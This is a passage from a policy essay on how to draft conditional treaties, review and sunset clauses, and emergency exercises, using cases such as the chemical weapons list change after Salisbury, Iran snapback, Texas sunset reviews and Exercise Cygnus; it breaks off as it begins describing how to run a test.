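The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its lists of chemicals. States were slow to use it in response to the poisoning of a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury on March 4, 2018. According to Kelle, delegates began calling for a change in April without fully realizing that a member state had to request it formally. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made that request only in October.

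The convention's Executive Council approved their proposal in January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. The change would have been adopted if no member had objected within 90 days. Russia objected in April, while Burundi objected to the council's rejection of a separate Russian proposal. Both proposals therefore went to the full conference in November.

Russia dropped its opposition after other states accepted its own additions to the list, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The changes took effect in June 2020, 180 days after official notice and about 27 months after the poisoning. They could have taken effect in October 2019 if nobody had objected.

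So the state that Britain blamed for the attack could delay the response by eight months and bargain over its content. It could not easily stop the change, because objecting only sent the matter to the conference. The seven months before anyone made a formal request added nearly as much delay, most of which a rehearsal or a prepared form could have prevented.

### Restoring sanctions on Iran

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but expected Russia or China to veto any new ones. The deal therefore included a mechanism known as snapback. If a participant reports a significant breach, the Security Council has to vote within 30 days on continuing the relief, and the old sanctions return unless that resolution passes (UN News, 2025). Any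 permanent member can therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and Russia and China cannot use a veto to block their return.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on August 28, 2025, less than two months before the snapback provision was due to expire. A Security Council resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions (Massoud, 2025, *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*). The sanctions returned on September 27, including an arms embargo and a ban on transfers of nuclear technology.

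The legal mechanism worked on time, but Iran, Russia and China refused to accept the result. Iran's president called it "unfair, unjust and illegal", Rudaw reported. By August 2026, Security Council members had failed for eight months to agree on who should chair their committees that year (Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). In September, Russia and China vetoed an extension for the experts who monitor the sanctions. Russia argued that the 2015 resolution had expired, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

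The drafters protected the sanctions from a veto, but not the monitoring. They should have made the experts' mandate and budget return automatically too. They also left room for argument over who could trigger snapback. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to use snapback in 2020, but most Security Council members held that it had given up that right.

### The pandemic agreement and its missing annex

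Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement at the World Health Assembly on May 20, 2025. It is meant to arrange cooperation before the next outbreak, but it has not taken effect. States postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. They cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex.

Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments they make during a pandemic, at least half of it as donations. The dispute is over what a company must promise before it can use a pathogen. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Africa Group and several other countries insisted that access to pathogens and sharing of benefits are inseparable. The group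 proposes that countries or regions keep control of samples and data. Manufacturers would have to agree to conditions on access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

One argument against strict conditions is that companies can often find a pathogen's genetic sequence elsewhere. Pakistan, speaking for its region, replied that finding a sequence elsewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they get in return.

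Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reported that even the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential remained unsettled in September. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and now aim for May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). After that, 60 states have to ratify the Pandemic Agreement. The United States took no part in the final talks in 2025.

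Countries know which of them have large vaccine industries, so they negotiate behind only a partial veil of ignorance. Nobody knows where the next pandemic will start, which should in theory help them agree. Poorer countries remember waiting for COVID vaccines, and access to pathogens is one of the few things they can bargain with, so it is reasonable for them to insist on contracts first, though the delay leaves everybody without an agreement. WHO's members managed a similar exchange for influenza in a framework adopted in 2011, after Indonesia had stopped sharing bird flu samples. That suggests the remaining annex is achievable, but the influenza talks took about four years.

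UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a broader plan, called an emergency platform, in 2021 and set out the details in 2023. It would have been a set of agreed procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, banks and companies after a shock that affected much of the world. The possible shocks included the release of a biological agent and a major event in outer space, so the platform would have suited hazards that nobody could identify in advance.

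Some governments feared that the platform would weaken their sovereignty. The Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted in September 2024, did not create it. The pact instead asked the Secretary-General to consider how to strengthen the UN's response within his existing authority and in consultation with member states. He can still call a meeting, but governments have not committed to any action if he does.

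### A treaty on advanced AI as a template

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Its main obligations would apply when a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Public AI safety institutes would test the model at intervals during development, and accredited auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make the developer pause. The institutes would also set and revise the computing threshold.

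This is a useful template because states would agree on the inspectors, the test and the response before they knew which model might be dangerous. They would still have to agree on a compute threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the lowest threshold between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold range.

Enforcement is the weak point. Each state would have to halt its own companies, and institutes might be able to run the most revealing tests only on models developed in their own country. China would then have to trust an American institute's verdict on an American model, and vice versa. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, and say the treaty would be effective only if both countries joined. They recognise that governments may not agree to it until AI has caused visible harm.

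A treaty on mirror ribosomes could borrow the structure of an agreement on AI training, but not its method of measurement. Training a large model takes many specialised chips from a few suppliers, whereas a ribosome project might fit in an ordinary laboratory. Inspectors would have to rely on sales of long mirror DNA, funding records and laboratory visits. A determined government could hide this evidence more easily than a data centre.

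### Space rules that start at a set size

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest rules on taking resources in space that would take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. The rules might ban ownership, for example, or require UN approval. States could agree to them before any company has space mining interests to protect.

The definition needs work. The Space Foundation, an American nonprofit, put the space economy at $613 billion in 2024, more than 0.5% of world output. Most of that came from satellites and the services that depend on them. On this measure, satellite broadband and navigation could trigger the rules before any mining had begun.

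If the measure covered only materials extracted beyond Earth, a 1% trigger would come too late. By then the industry would be earning over $1 trillion a year, and its owners would have a great deal to defend. A better trigger would be a small amount of extraction, such as the first 100 tonnes removed for sale. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest starting the rules when AI begins to accelerate research rapidly. That would come earlier, but states would have to agree that the acceleration had begun.

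### Verification, outsiders and withdrawal

Compliance with the Montreal Protocol is unusually easy to check because CFCs mix into the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Few of the hazards considered here would leave such clear evidence before an accident.

A right to inspect is worth little if states are reluctant to use it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection at short notice when they suspect a breach, but none has ever done so. Even after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain did not invoke the convention's formal procedure for clarifying suspicions. Routine visits are better because they don't require one state to accuse another.

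States outside an agreement can undermine it by attracting the work that its members restrict. The Montreal Protocol addressed this by banning its members from trading the listed chemicals with states that stayed out. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar proposal for AI, in which countries certified as meeting AI standards would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Such pressure works only if the members include important markets and suppliers, so the Montreal Protocol could not enter into force until states responsible for two-thirds of consumption had joined. Requiring particular states by name is riskier. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and some still have not.

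Few states will join an agreement they can never leave, but a short notice period lets a state prepare in secret and then withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. If research ran ten times faster, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. A longer notice period helps only if inspections continue throughout it. A departing state should not keep samples or data it received as a member.

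### The minimum clauses

A conditional agreement needs at least these clauses:

1. **Scope:** The agreement defines the acts it covers by class of harm, so that each new version does not need an amendment.
2. **Entry into force:** It starts when enough states have joined to cover most of the relevant industry or research, without giving any named state a veto.
3. **Trigger:** A scientific panel that no single state controls publishes the measurement. Any member can request a decision, using a form agreed in advance.
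4. **Automatic response:** The agreed restrictions begin within 30 days of the trigger unless two-thirds of members vote to stop them. The inspectors' mandate and budget begin at the same time.
5. **Adjustment:** Members can change limits and lists by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. Changes bind everyone after six months.
6. **Inspection:** Routine visits start when the agreement does, so that inspectors know what normal work looks like before the trigger.
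7. **Benefits:** States and companies sign contracts to share products when they receive samples or data.
8. **Outsiders:** Members restrict trade in the materials needed for the hazardous work with states that have not joined, and lift the restrictions when those states accept the same inspections.
9. **Withdrawal:** A state gives at least a year's notice, accepts inspections until it leaves, and returns or destroys sensitive material that it received under the agreement.

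## Building in review and expiry dates

A rule or agreement normally stays in force until somebody changes it, even if the science behind it has changed. Drafters can plan for this by specifying in the original text when the rule will be reviewed. The four main ways to do this differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

| Device | What starts it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A date | The rule ends |
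| Review clause | A date | The rule stays, and the agency has missed a deadline |
| Event-driven review | An accident, a discovery or a petition | The rule stays |
| Planned adaptation | A date or an event, with a research programme behind it | The rule stays, but evidence about it keeps coming in |

Planned adaptation is a scheduled or event-driven review plus the money and people to find out whether the rule's assumptions were right.

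### Five programmes out of 32

American presidents have often told agencies to re-examine their old rules. Carter did so in 1978, Reagan in 1981 and Clinton in 1993, and in 1992 the first President Bush gave agencies 90 days to review all their regulations. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for the results of these orders. Only Bush's order left a public record. It covered nearly 40 agencies but yielded only eleven items worth investigating.

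McCray and colleagues added nine government-wide initiatives and twelve programmes that lawyers and officials had told them about, bringing their list to 32. They then dropped any that agencies had not verifiably carried out or that changed only minor procedures, which cut the list by more than half. Six of those dropped were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them.

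Some of the remaining programmes studied old rules without changing them. The highway safety agency published a series of reports on how well its rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used a report to revise a rule. Others changed rules without studying how the old ones had worked. Only five programmes did both, and they dealt with air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

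Five out of 32 (16%) isn't a reliable estimate of how common planned adaptation is, because McCray and colleagues found many of their cases by asking around and their survey is now 17 years old. The six untraceable promises are more worrying for anyone drafting a review clause, because most review clauses contain a promise to look again in five years.

### Particles in the air

The most developed of the five programmes covers the US Environmental Protection Agency's limits on common air pollutants. In 1977 Congress required the agency to review each limit every five years, a detail legislators added at the last minute. Research staff summarise what scientists know about a pollutant's health effects, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary. Policy officials then consider whether to propose a new limit.

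This has worked best for particles. The original limit covered all airborne particles, because people were worried about visible smoke. Later studies linked illness more closely to small particles, so the agency changed the limit to cover those under 10 micrometres across, then added a second limit for those under 2.5. Congress gave the agency more research money than it had asked for, and the money paid for a ten-year programme, advised by the National Academies, on the questions the next reviews would have to answer.

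Particle limits deserved the effort because they appear to account for about two-thirds of the measured benefits of US regulation. The White House budget office attributed about three-quarters of those benefits to clean-air rules, and another analyst credited particle controls with 90% of that share. These estimates are very uncertain.

Even this programme has missed its deadlines. The agency finished particle reviews in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, or about every eight years. It began several reviews of other pollutants only after opponents sued. The limit for lead stayed the same for 30 years, until the agency cut it by 90% in 2008. McCray and colleagues suggest that a cycle longer than five years may be good enough, given the pace of science. That is reasonable at the old pace, but such a cycle would be too slow if science moved ten times faster.

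### Investigators on call

Aviation safety reviews follow events instead of set dates, so the government plans the capacity to investigate in advance. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, sends a team to investigate every civil aviation accident. The board also studies near misses and keeps a database that can reveal patterns no single crash would show.

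The board used to be part of the transport department. In 1974 a cargo door came off a DC-10 near Paris, and the crash killed 346 people. Critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the board's earlier recommendations about the doors. Congress made the board independent the following year. The board cannot change rules, but by 2009 it had made well over 10,000 recommendations across all kinds of transport, and the authorities had carried out more than 80% of them.

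All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. This is sensible, because officials who wrote a rule may not be the best judges of whether it was a mistake. But the separation depends on who controls appointments. In 2018 the Environmental Protection Agency dismissed the specialist panel helping to review the particle limits. The agency kept the limits unchanged in 2020, and a new administration tightened the main limit in 2024.

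The nutrition programmes had a simpler problem, which shows that a review schedule needs a budget. Scientists reviewed the recommended daily allowances about every five years until core funding from the National Institutes of Health ended in 1995. After that, each review needed its own sponsors, and the one on vitamin D and calcium needed nine government agencies.

### Why agencies resist

No agency in the survey had enthusiastically asked for planned adaptation, and outsiders had usually imposed it where it existed. Officials have some respectable reasons to be reluctant. It seems unfair to punish a company for breaking a rule that the agency may soon relax. An agency that changes its mind looks weak or open to political pressure. Writing new rules also already stretches its budget.

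Companies and campaigners both complain about existing rules, but they and regulators may all have reasons to avoid reviews. In IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a report on a London conference, Kenneth Oye, one of the survey's authors, explains that established companies have grown up under the current rules, prefer them, and expect revisions to make them stricter. Regulators fear instead that reopening a rule will invite demands to abolish it. McCray and colleagues speculate that campaigners don't want to keep fighting the same battle against richer opponents.

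The best argument for requiring agencies to review their rules is that reviews create demand for evidence. If everyone regards a rule as permanent, nobody has much reason to pay for research into whether it works. A fixed review date gives scientists and their funders a deadline. A legislature that wants planned adaptation for AI-accelerated science should therefore require the reviews by law and fund them, rather than leave them to the regulator.

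### Abolition by default in Texas

A sunset clause puts much more pressure on people to act. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and dozens of other states soon followed. Texas adopted its version in 1977, partly because people saw government agencies as inefficient and outdated, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). Most Texas agencies face abolition on a set date, usually every twelve years, unless the legislature passes a bill to keep them. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews each agency beforehand and proposes changes.

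The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews since 1977. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, about 7% of the number of reviews, and merged or transferred another 54. The commission claims $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue. Since 2001 the legislature has enacted 80% of the commission's recommendations.

These figures come from the commission itself, which has good reason to make itself look useful. But the 80% is plausible, because legislators must pass a bill to keep an agency and can include the recommendations in it. The Texas sunset process is mostly a review that legislators cannot ignore. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that lobbyists have learned to use the same bills to expand government.

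Politicians can use an expiry date as leverage for other demands. In 2017 the Texas lieutenant governor used the approaching expiry of the state's medical board to force a special session on unrelated bills, including one about which toilets transgender people could use. A Mercatus Center study concludes that sunset review is best understood as a bargaining tool that increases a legislature's influence over agencies.

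Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 statistical study of the states that he co-wrote. The study linked sunsets for whole agencies to the most consistent gains, though these varied a lot between states. Sunsets for individual rules helped only where legislators really examined the rule and it lapsed unless they acted. Where nobody believed the threat of expiry, the dates became symbolic.

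### The case for temporary laws

In *Temporary Legislation*, the legal scholar Gersen (2007) points out that a significant share of Congress's work consists of laws that expire unless it renews them. He thinks temporary laws are particularly suitable for newly recognised risks, because legislators know little when they first act and may be panicking. An expiry date lets them correct a mistake without assembling a majority for repeal. It can also draw information out of lobbyists, who must explain at each renewal why the law should continue.

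Kysar (2011) disagrees with Gersen, arguing that expiry dates do not usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Two recent American cases support Kysar more than Gersen.

### Two security laws that ran out

From 2007, the US government required chemical sites that terrorists might attack or steal from to meet 18 security standards. About 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities counted as high-risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency inspected them and checked staff and visitors against the terrorist watchlist.

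The programme's legal authority ended on July 28, 2023. The House had voted overwhelmingly to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected in the Senate. Kinnard and Santana reported in *The US government is eager to restore powers to keep dangerous chemicals* that Paul thought the rules favoured big companies and guessed that sites would keep their fences and barbed wire without them. He offered to vote for renewal if the Senate also adopted his plan to score all proposed programmes for duplication.

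Congress has not restored the programme. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, describes it as discontinued and says that owners now decide how much security they need. Inspectors would have made about 6,400 more inspections by now at the pre-lapse rate of 160 a month. The agency's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, which also reduced the voluntary help that had partly replaced the inspections.

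Company representatives told GAO that they missed the watchlist checks most, because only the government can do them. The checks had covered about 500,000 people and cost about $500,000 a year. They had flagged more than ten people with terrorist ties in all, according to Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress*. That is less than $400,000 per person flagged, though the flags do not show that any of them was planning an attack. GAO recommended setting up voluntary checks, but the agency did not agree.

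Paul may have been right that most companies would protect themselves, but the rule's expiry also ended the means of checking. The agency has not assessed how the lapse affected security, and it no longer keeps its old inspection data in a form that GAO could readily review.

The other law, from 2015, protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government or one another. It had a ten-year sunset clause so that Congress could revise it. It expired on September 30, 2025, just before the government shut down, and Congress has since extended it in one funding bill after another. The deal that reopened the government extended it to January 30, 2026. On February 3, Congress retroactively renewed it until the end of September (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). The latest stopgap moved the date to December 11 (DiMolfetta,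 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

That makes four expiry dates in less than 15 months. In early November, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that the House version of the annual defence bill contained a ten-year renewal and the Senate version did not. Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will support a long renewal only if it includes an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The Trump administration wants a renewal without conditions.

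The practical damage from this lapse seems small. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that exchange threat data, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that sharing had not changed much, although uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. He also wants Congress to update the law's definitions for AI. The sunset clause was supposed to make legislators reconsider the law, but so far they have argued about something else. The February renewal changed only the expiry date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

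Drafters can make it harder for legislators to block a renewal to win concessions on other issues. They can guarantee a vote on renewal alone, with no amendments, and keep the expiry date away from budget deadlines. They can also let a protective rule continue for a year after its expiry date, which gives legislators time to finish debating. Texas does something similar by giving an abolished agency a year to wind up its work.

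### A review every six months

If research moved ten times faster, an agency that reviews a rule every five years would face fifty years' worth of change, at today's pace, between reviews. It would have to review the rule every six months to keep that to five years' worth.

That is still too generous, because a review takes time. If an agency stops collecting evidence three months before its revised rule takes effect, the evidence is already three months old on the rule's first day and keeps ageing until the next revision. To keep the evidence from getting more than six months old, the agency has to revise the rule every three months. The table shows the longest allowable gap between revisions if a rule may never fall more than five years behind, measured at the old pace.

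| From last evidence to new rule | Old pace | Three times faster | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 59 months | 19 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 57 months | 17 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 54 months | 14 months | Impossible |
| 12 months | 48 months | 8 months | Impossible |

Ordinary rule-making is much slower than this. In 2022 Congress told the US cybersecurity agency to write a rule on reporting cyberattacks. The agency published a draft in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline, and sent the final text for clearance in October 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The step from draft to clearance took 30 months, and science moving at ten times its old pace would go through 25 years' worth of change in that time.

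The workload of frequent reviews is also a problem. An agency that reviews each of its 20 rules every five years averages four reviews a year. On a six-month cycle it would do 40, and companies and the public would have to respond to each one.

The World Health Organization recommends strains for influenza vaccines twice a year, once for each hemisphere. The US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, which McCray and colleagues suggest studying, normally meets eight times a year. Both bodies answer a narrow question using continuously collected data, and both have the authority to decide without writing a new rule. A regulator could update the numbers and lists attached to a rule in the same way, such as the concentration at which a toxin requires a licence. It could review the rest of the rule, including who needs a licence and what rights they have, only every five years.

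### When an event starts the review

Event-driven review avoids much of the wasted work, because nobody reopens a rule when nothing has happened. It also speeds up automatically when discoveries come faster, provided the investigators can keep up. The public may also accept a change more easily after a clear event, as Oye argued at the London conference.

But aviation is an unusually favourable case. A crash is obvious, investigators can examine the wreckage, and what they learn can make later flights safer. With an organism that spreads by itself, the first escape might leave no chance to apply the lesson. Harm that builds up slowly may never produce an event that prompts an investigation. Oye's list of failures includes regulators' long delay in acting on research showing that trans fats were harmful.

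An event-driven system for laboratories would therefore have to investigate near misses, such as a failed filter or an unexpected result in a contained experiment. Staff would need to be able to report them without losing their jobs. Outsiders should also be able to start a review. Since 1946, Americans have had the right to petition an agency to change a rule, and the agency must explain any refusal. Requiring a reply within 60 days would make this right more useful for fast-moving science.

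Rules still need review dates. If an agency hears of no events for two years, the rule may be working well or the reporting system may have broken down, and the agency could find out which only through a scheduled review. It seems best to let events trigger most reviews and to set a date for one in case no event does.

### Rules that companies can plan around

Frequent revision can discourage investment in safety. Suppose a laboratory is considering containment equipment that will take five years to pay for itself, and each review has a 10% chance of making the equipment useless. With a single review in that time, the equipment has a 90% chance of staying useful long enough to pay for itself. With ten reviews, one every six months, the chance falls to 0.9^10, or about 35%. The laboratory might sensibly decide not to buy the equipment, even though it is the safer option.

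Rules that never change can be wasteful, though McCray and colleagues suspect that companies think "better a poorly conceived rule than a changing rule". At the London conference, the engineer Granger Morgan described how regulators once required extra metal in cast parts because nobody fully understood casting. Engineers now understand it well, but the requirement remains. Morgan worried that regulators would do the same with 3D-printed metal.

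A review can also unsettle companies without teaching anyone much. In 2012 the US government set fuel-economy targets for cars up to 2025 and promised a mid-term review. In January 2017, days before President Obama left office, the Environmental Protection Agency completed its part of the review and kept the targets. In April 2018, under President Trump, the agency decided they were too strict. Oil prices and car sales had shifted since 2012, but the change of administration was the main difference between the two decisions.

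Regulators can give companies some protection by saying in advance what kind of evidence would lead them to tighten or loosen the rule. They can also promise that any equipment meeting the rule when a laboratory buys it will remain acceptable for, say, five years, unless new evidence shows a serious danger. That exception has to be narrow, or the promise will be worth little to investors, but it should override the promise when an organism could spread beyond recall.

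### Choosing the default

The default matters only when nobody acts, so drafters should compare the harm from inaction in each case. Let f be the chance that nobody acts in time, q the chance that the rule is out of date by then, H the harm if a useful rule lapses, and B the burden if an outdated rule continues. The expected losses are

with a sunset clause: f × (1 − q) × H

with a review clause: f × q × B

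Suppose a chemical security rule has a 30% chance of being out of date. Its lapse would do 100 units of harm if people still needed it, and keeping it would waste 10 if they did not. If legislators fail to act, a sunset clause ends the rule, for an expected loss of 70, while a review clause leaves it in place, for an expected loss of 3. A sunset clause makes legislators more likely to act, but it would have to cut the chance of inaction by about 96% to match the review clause. Now suppose an emergency power is 80% likely to be unnecessary, its lapse would do 20 units of harm if it were needed, and keeping it would waste 50 if it were not. The expected losses from inaction are then 4 with a sunset clause and 40 with a review clause, so the power should have a sunset clause.

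Expiry dates are a particularly bad fit for bans on things that are becoming more attractive, because they let everyone leave without penalty just as the ban starts to matter. The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons showed this.

| Kind of rule | Best default | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on an act that could do irreversible harm | Stays in force | Reviews after new evidence, and at least every five years |
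| Safety programme with inspections | Stays in force | Planned adaptation, with its own research budget |
| Technical limit or list | Old value stays until the regulator replaces it | Revision every six months, or faster |
| Pause on useful research | Expires after one or two years | Published criteria for ending or extending it |
| Exemption from ordinary law, such as a liability shield | Expires after five to ten years | A vote on renewal alone, and a year's grace |
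| Emergency power over people or companies | Expires within weeks or months | A fresh vote for each extension |

One law may need several of these defaults. In the sample clause on dangerous microbes, the licensing requirement would have no expiry date, and the regulator would revise its two lists every six months. If legislators also let inspectors enter private garages without a warrant, that power should expire after a year or two, because the few people it affects would struggle to get it repealed.

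## Testing the preparations before they are needed

Rules, triggers and review dates can look complete on paper and still fail in the first week of an emergency. COVID-19 was the largest test so far of preparing without knowing which hazard will come. Governments had expected a pandemic for decades but could not know which pathogen would cause it.

### Ready for flu

Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Officials believed they could adapt it to other respiratory diseases, and called this being "ready for flu, ready for anything". In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. Hallett, the retired judge who chairs Britain's COVID-19 inquiry, concludes in her *Module 1 report* (2024) that the country was badly prepared and that the government virtually abandoned the strategy when the virus arrived.

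The planners assumed that in the worst case half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those would die, which meant up to 837,500 deaths in a 2020 population of 67 million. They thought nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so they concentrated on coping with the deaths and hardly considered mass testing, quarantine or lockdowns. A separate programme for rare, dangerous infections such as Ebola included tracing and isolation, but its four new centres for airborne diseases had eight beds between them. Neither plan provided for containing a coronavirus that spread as widely as flu.

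Britain's pandemic plan would probably have failed even against flu, though Hallett says the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic". In October 2016, more than 950 people rehearsed a flu pandemic for three days in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans and resources could not cope with a severe one. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that assuming the virus would spread regardless was a bigger mistake than planning for flu. South Korea's experience supports his view, but he had an interest in blaming a strategy that he had left unchanged.

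Exercise Cygnus produced 22 lessons. The ministerial committee that ordered a response to them did not meet again after February 2017, and the board doing the work did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for leaving the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, nearly four years after the exercise, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. The UK Government's *About Exercise Cygnus* states that actions on all 22 recommendations "have been taken forward", which does not necessarily mean they were completed.

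An earlier exercise, Exercise Alice, had come closer to the real hazard. In February 2016, it simulated a MERS coronavirus outbreak that grew from three patients to 50. It produced 12 actions, including a briefing on South Korea's recent outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone and completed neither of those two.

Some of the preparation for leaving the EU turned out to be useful. Ministers told the inquiry that it had given the government about 15,000 extra staff, larger stocks of critical medicines and a better understanding of supply chains. This is modest evidence that building general capacity helps, though the ministers were defending their own decision to move people off pandemic work.

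### Crimson Contagion

The United States ran a similar exercise in 2019. The City of Chicago (2019) lists its four stages, from a discussion among federal health staff in January to a four-day exercise in August with local, state and federal agencies and private companies. In the scenario, tourists spread a new flu from China, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, according to HuffPost.

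The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) led the exercise. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists legal powers first among its key findings, ahead of funding and planning. Participants found that the laws putting HHS in charge of a flu pandemic were inadequate and often conflicted.

The report is dated January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, says the administration did little about many of the lessons. It would be unfair to blame the whole failure on what happened after August, because five months was too short to pass and carry out major legislation. But the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) found in a majority report that experts had been warning about gaps in planning for decades.

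### What South Korea changed after MERS

In 2015 a single traveller brought MERS to South Korea. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed at least 36, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*. Testing was a bottleneck. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* reports that the national disease agency did every test itself until May 30, when it brought in 17 regional laboratories, and that 40 hospitals joined only on June 6.

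The government then added two clauses to the regulations under its Medical Device Act. In a public health emergency, the head of the disease agency can now ask the drug regulator to exempt a test kit from the usual examination. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* points out that the clauses covered only devices such as test kits, so the government could not have used them to approve a new vaccine or drug.

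The government opened this procedure for COVID-19 in late January 2020. Laboratories could use an authorised kit six days later, on February 4, according to *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management*, though *COVID-19 in South Korea* dates the first approval to February 7. Both dates are less than three weeks after the country's first case. By the end of February, laboratories could run more than 15,000 tests a day.

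The legal power alone does not explain this speed. The United States had held a similar power since 2004 and also used it on February 4, to authorise a kit from its own disease agency. Some of those kits gave faulty results, and until February 29 other laboratories needed separate authorisations for their own tests. South Korean officials had already been working with several manufacturers, so they did not depend on one kit. Reuters reported that about two dozen South Korean experts had also practised in December 2019, working through a scenario in which a family came home from China with an unknown pneumonia.

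By the end of 2020, South Korea had recorded fewer than 1,000 deaths from COVID-19 and Britain more than 70,000. New powers only partly explain the difference. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* also credits new isolation wards and a public that remembered MERS and followed advice more closely than in 2015. *COVID-19 in South Korea* is more critical, noting that the government never built the specialised hospitals it needed. South Korea was also somewhat lucky that, after preparing for MERS, it faced another coronavirus. Its reforms would have helped much less against a disease that was easy to test for but hard to treat.

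### The index that ranked America first

In October 2019 two American nonprofit organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which gave 195 countries a score out of 100 for their ability to prevent and handle outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. South Korea was ninth, and New Zealand, which kept Covid-19 out for most of 2020 and 2021, was 35th.

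In early studies of the index, Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that it did not predict how well wealthy countries responded to COVID-19. Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores tended to have a heavier burden of the disease.

Those studies relied on the deaths countries reported. Rich countries tend to score well, count their dead carefully and have many old people, whom the virus was far more likely to kill. Differences in counting and age can greatly affect the results.

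| | Country A, rich and old | Country B, poor and young |
|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths per million | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of deaths reported | 95% | 20% |
| Reported deaths per million | 1,900 | 200 |
| Risk of death if infected, because of age | 4 times B's | As in B |
| Actual deaths per million, adjusted for age | 500 | 1,000 |

On reported deaths, country A did more than nine times worse. After both corrections, it did twice as well.

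Ledesma and colleagues (2023), some of whom had worked on the index, made corrections of this kind by using estimates of excess deaths (those above the normal number) and adjusting for age. After these corrections, countries with higher scores had lower death rates, although the United States still did much worse than expected from its score. A large study in *The Lancet* in 2022 had also adjusted for age and found no meaningful link between the index and infection or fatality rates, but it did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another.

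The index is a weak guide to any one country, though its early critics were probably wrong to call it useless. It mostly records whether laws, plans and laboratories exist. In the World Health Organization's external evaluations, outside experts and officials from several ministries examine a country's capacities together and more closely, usually for about a week. WHO's *Many hands, one goal* (2026) counts 196 of these evaluations in 130 countries. An evaluator can confirm that a minister is allowed to close a laboratory, but finding out whether the minister would do it on a Friday night with incomplete evidence requires a test.

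### How to run a test

A useful exercise needs a scenario that participants have not seen, the officials who would really decide, the laws actually in force, a clock and a written log. It could run like this:

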